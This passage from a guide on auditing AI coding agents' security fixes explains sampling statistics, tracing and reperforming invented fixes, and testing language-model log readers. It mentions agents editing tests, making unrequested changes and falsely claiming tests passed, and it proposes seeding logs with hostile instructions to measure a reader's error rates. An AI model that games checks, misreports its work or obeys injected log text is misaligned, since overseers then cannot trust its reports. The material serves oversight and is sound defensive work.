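A sample from the ticket system would have missed all eight, as would a test of all 1,200 findings, because the eight aren't in that system. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, gives a similar example for accounts, in which an auditor can't find unrecorded sales by sampling recorded ones but can find them by starting from the shipping documents.

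A random sample of 52 merges from the platform's list has about an 85% chance of including at least one of the eight. Matching the complete lists finds all eight, and a program can do most of the matching. The auditor still needs the ticket system as a starting point, because a finding that somebody marked as fixed without changing any code appears only there.

### How many items to test

Some checks take too long to repeat for every item, such as reading a review or rebuilding an old test environment. For these, the auditor draws a random sample. If a share *p* of a large population are exceptions, the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains none is:

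(1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor who wants 95% confidence that the exception rate is below 5% needs a sample so large that a population with a 5% rate would produce no exceptions at most one time in twenty:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The sample therefore needs 59 items. If the auditor finds one exception among them, the rate in the sample is only 1.7%, but the upper limit for the population rises to about 8%. The limit is the value of *p* at which a sample would have at most one exception 5% of the time:

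(1 − p)⁵⁹ + 59p(1 − p)⁵⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 7.8%

An auditor who wants to allow for one exception and still support a rate below 5% has to plan to test 93 items from the start. If the auditor instead tests 59 items and adds 34 more only if one is an exception, a population with a 5% exception rate would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

The PCAOB gives a similar example where the auditor can accept an exception rate of up to 5%. Finding no exceptions in a sample of 60 supports the conclusion that the rate is within that limit, while finding two or more may not. The example doesn't cover finding exactly one, but that is too many at 95% confidence, because a population with a 5% exception rate would produce one or none in 19% of such samples.

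The formula assumes that the population is much larger than the sample. For the 240 fixed findings in the invented quarter, a 5% rate means 12 exceptions, and the chance that a sample of *n* misses them all is:

C(228, n) / C(240, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The chance is 5.3% for 51 items and 4.9% for 52, so the auditor needs 52. A common shortcut, which divides 59 by 1 + 58/240, gives 48. That is slightly too few, because a sample of 48 would miss all 12 exceptions 6.4% of the time. If the 52 items contain no exceptions, the auditor can be 95% confident that the 240 contain at most 11. If the sample contains one exception, that limit rises to 19, or 7.9%.

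| Group | Size | Items to test for a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 300 | 54 |
| Rejected | 540 | 56 |
| Fixed | 240 | 52 |
| Open | 90 | All, with a program that checks ages and deadlines |
| Risk accepted | 30 | All |

Each result applies only to the group the sample came from. A clean sample of fixed findings is no evidence about the 540 rejections, where a wrong decision leaves a real flaw in the software.

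The auditor should choose the items at random from the whole quarter, and only after the company has handed over the full lists. If the company knew the selection in advance, it could tidy up those records. Audit firms can't limit or influence which of their audits the PCAOB inspects, according to its *2026 inspections procedures*.

If the run log for a selected item is missing, the auditor shouldn't replace the item with another, because that would let a company improve its results by losing records. Under PCAOB standards, the auditor ordinarily counts an item as an exception if neither the planned test nor a suitable alternative can be done.

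The auditor can use the same 52 items to test both the approvals and the fixes, but has to count the exceptions separately because a patch can fail one test and pass the other. Two controls that only work together should count as one. For example, an approval protects the main code only if the approved commit is the one that was merged.

### Rare and serious failures

Suppose that just one of the 240 fixes contains a back door. A random sample of 52 has a 22% chance of including it. The exception rate is only 0.4%, but this one change matters more than dozens of late approvals. For failures like this, the auditor also needs to select items deliberately:

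- every fix for a critical flaw;
- every merge in which somebody overrode a check;
- patches in which the agent edited tests or the release script;
- runs with gaps in the log, or with a long delay before the witness received its numbers;
- the first runs under each new configuration;
- large changes that somebody approved within a minute or two.

Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, an auditor can't project results from items selected this way to the whole population. If three of 20 suspicious merges are exceptions, that doesn't mean that 15% of all merges are. The auditor should therefore record the two selections separately, even if some items are in both.

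The deliberate selection can still change the conclusion. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does. For example, one merge by an agent that had no right to merge may be enough to conclude that the control over merges doesn't work.

### Following F-204 in both directions

Suppose the random sample includes F-204, an invented example. The auditor first follows it forward from the intake record to run R-3118, pull request 881, the merged commit e90d and the package of release 4.2.1. At each step, the auditor looks up the next identifier in the system that created it instead of clicking a link in the ticket, because the link might lead to the wrong run.

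To trace backward, the auditor starts from a merge on the platform's list. From merge e90d, for example, the auditor should reach F-204 through the approved commit a2c9, the agent's commit 8d1f and the run log. Tracing forward reveals fixes that never reached a release, and tracing backward reveals changes that nobody asked for.

The auditor then recomputes the digests of the reproducer, the run log and the package. The log has two digests. The signed statement about the commit contains 40ac, the digest of the whole log file, while the witness has e6b4, the latest digest in the chain of records. An auditor who compared the two by mistake would see a mismatch that looked like tampering, even if nobody had touched the log.

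The auditor needs configuration C-57, which was in force on 15 January, not the one the company uses at the time of the audit. After checking the manifest's digest, the auditor compares a few tool calls with the manifest's permissions and approval rules to see whether the harness followed them.

Next, the auditor runs reproducer 9ac2 on releases 4.2.0 and 4.2.1. AS 1105 calls this reperformance, the independent execution of a procedure that the company originally performed. The auditor uses a separate machine and the saved container, because a current web server might block the request by itself. There are four possible results:

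| On 4.2.0 | On 4.2.1 | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the file | Fetches nothing | The fix stops this request |
| Fetches the file | Fetches the file | The flaw is still open |
| Fetches nothing | Fetches nothing | Nothing about the fix; the environment may be wrong |
| Fetches nothing | Fetches the file | The packages may be swapped, or the new release may have introduced the flaw |

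The auditor should add at least one request that isn't in the company's tests, such as a file name that combines two kinds of encoding.

Last, the auditor talks to the second maintainer, who approved pull request 881. The PCAOB wants auditors doing a walkthrough to ask probing questions that go beyond the single case. The auditor could ask what was wrong with 8d1f, what the maintainer would have done if a test had failed, and who approves changes to the download code when both maintainers are away.

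The auditor needs to check the answers against the records. According to the review record for pull request 881, the second maintainer read the log of R-3118 before approving the change. The custody record for that log has no entry for this access. The maintainer may have read a copy elsewhere, the storage system may have failed to record the access, or the review record may be wrong.

In the invented case, the maintainer explains that the first maintainer attached a copy of the log to the pull request. The auditor finds the attachment, computes its digest and gets 40ac, so the copy is identical to the stored log. This match supports the explanation, but it can't show how carefully the maintainer read the copy.

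### Using a model to read the logs

Reading logs takes so long that an auditor may want a language model to read them first. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that three experts spent 84 hours marking the main mistake in 184 logs of failed runs. At that rate, about 27 minutes per log, one person would need about 110 hours for the 240 logs of the invented quarter.

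Zhang and colleagues used the 184 logs to build a test called Who&When, in which a model has to find the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They tried giving the model the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose the half that contained the mistake. In these early trials, the best accuracy was only 14.2% for identifying the step responsible for the failure and 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent. Even the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

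*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find errors in agent logs. It used 148 logs containing 841 errors, and some of the logs came from agents that repair software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on a measure that requires identifying both the type and the location of an error.

These results are now out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When logs. The models found the responsible step in 43% to 52% of the short runs, which averaged nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which averaged 29. The percentages for the longer runs are consistent with a test of only 28 logs, so they can't establish which model is best. A run that repairs software can be much longer than 29 steps.

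A better method also helps to find the step where a failure began. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used the results of earlier steps, then traces the failure back through that map. This identified the exact step in 49% to 53% of the Who&When logs, depending on the model, compared with 15% to 38% for the three original methods with the same models. If an answer within three steps of the right one also counts, DeFA's score rises to between 69% and 72%, but that allows up to seven positions, which is most of a nine-step log.

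Deng and colleagues got 76% to 80% on 300 text logs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the makers of that collection inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, so they know exactly where the error is. But an inserted error may stand out more than a natural one, so the auditor shouldn't expect the same rate on real logs.

An audit also differs from these tests in what the model has to find. Who&When contains only failed runs, and the model has to name one decisive mistake in each. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that a run may contain other poor steps. An auditor wants to find every broken rule, mostly in runs that succeeded. A model used for auditing must also be able to answer that the agent did nothing wrong. Even among 100 failed runs, *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) found 12 that had failed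 for reasons other than the agent's behaviour.

Shah and Kathrotia cite two results that are closer to an audit. In a safety test on coding and terminal runs, standard models found at most 49% of violations. The violations more often involved the agent failing to do something required than doing something forbidden. In another study, a program that checked logs against fixed rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs had no approvals or times. If a log reader had both error rates and five of the 240 invented logs contained a violation, it would find two or three of the five and flag about 69 harmless logs.

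The auditor can measure a reader's error rates before relying on it:

1. Take logs that people have checked and found clean, and insert one known violation into each copy, such as a missing approval, an edited test or a false claim that all tests passed.
2. Put a hostile instruction in some of them, for example a code comment that tells the reader to ignore the next command.
3. Mix these logs with untouched ones, and count the missed violations and false alarms for each type.
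4. After the reader has processed the real logs, have a person read a random sample of those it passed.

The sampling formula also applies here. If the reader finds all 59 inserted violations of one type, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such violations. If a person checks 59 of the logs the reader passed and finds no violations, the auditor can be equally confident that fewer than 5% of the passed logs contain one that a person would notice. The auditor has to repeat the check whenever the reader's model or prompt changes.

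A flag from the reader counts as an exception only after a person has checked the event behind it. An ordinary program, without a model, can compare digests, times and commit identifiers for the whole population, and AS 1105 lists such automation as a reason to test every item.

The standards contain little specific guidance. The PCAOB has amended its rules on technology-assisted analysis, partly to clarify how auditors should investigate the items the analysis flags. But the amendments don't specifically address AI, according to the board's notice in the Federal Register.

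### Ranking the evidence

The PCAOB ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Inquiry produces the least, followed by observation, inspection of documents and reperformance. Observation ranks low partly because people may work differently when an auditor is watching. The table adapts this order to agents, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Invented example |
|---|---|
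| The agent's own statement | The closing message of R-3118, which claims that all tests passed |
| A person's answer | The second maintainer says that they read the run log |
| A record that the people under audit can edit | A note in the ticket that somebody approved the fix |
| A run log in protected storage | The harness's entry for the test script |
| A record from the system that carried out the action | The hosting platform's list of pushes |
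| A record that the auditor gets directly from an outsider | The witness's copy of the log's length and latest digest |
| A test that the auditor repeats | Reproducer 9ac2 on releases 4.2.0 and 4.2.1 |

The order is only a guide, because the evidence also has to fit the question. Running the reproducer is the best way to find out whether the fix works, but it doesn't show who approved the patch. The platform's record is better for that, even though it ranks lower in the table.

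### Exceptions and the report

An exception shows that something is missing or wrong, but it usually has several possible causes, and most of them are harmless.

| Exception | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Merge without a finding | Extra fix by an agent, lost identifier, wrong label, unauthorised change | Pull request and run log |
| Fixed finding without a merge | Changed setting instead of code, fix in another repository, mistaken closure | Reproducer on the current release |
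| Missing run log | No hook on a developer's machine, early deletion, failed export | Provider's usage records and other runs from that machine |
| Digest mismatch | New file format, late removal of personal data, tampering | Second copy and the witness's numbers |
| Unapproved configuration | Gradual rollout, changed instruction file, bypassed review | Change log and the run's first event |
| Approval of an earlier commit | Platform kept the approval after a new push | Platform settings and all other merges |
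| Approval by the person who started the run | The agent's account opened the pull request | Run log and the approval rule |
| Reproducer fails on the old version | Expired account, different web server, flaw that was never real | Original environment and intake record |
| Reproducer works on the new release | Incomplete patch, fix missing from the release branch | Build record |

Suppose the approval for one of the 52 fixes in the invented sample was for an earlier commit than the merged one. The sample then no longer supports an error rate below 5%. Before drawing more items, the auditor looks for the cause and finds that the platform kept approvals in place after a new push until the company changed the setting on 3 February.

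This cause could have affected any merge before that date, so the auditor uses a program to compare the approved commit with the last commit before the merge for all 240 fixes. The program finds five mismatches, including the one from the sample, all before 3 February. The auditor now has an exact count instead of an upper limit of 19.

The auditor should conclude that the control was inadequate before 3 February, even though most approvals in that period covered the right commit. The PCAOB accepts that an effective control can have some deviations, but the same design flaw in this control caused all five exceptions among the 240.

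The report should contain enough detail for a reader to judge the conclusion:

| Part of the report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | A second person approves the exact version that enters the main code |
| Population | 240 findings marked as fixed from 1 January to 31 March, matched with the platform's list of merges |
| Test | 52 random items by hand; all 240 by program for the approved commit |
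| Result | Five exceptions, all before 3 February |
| Cause | The platform kept approvals after a new push |
| Effect | Five changes contained lines that nobody had approved |
| Company's response | Changed the setting on 3 February; a second person has since reviewed the lines and found no flaw |

The auditor reports the eight merges without a finding separately, because they concern a different criterion and come from a full comparison. The auditor includes the explanations too, since two wrong labels are much less serious than one change that nobody can explain. For the other checks on the 52 fixes, the accurate wording is "no exceptions in the 52 items tested". "All fixes met the requirements" would also cover 188 fixes that the auditor never examined by hand.
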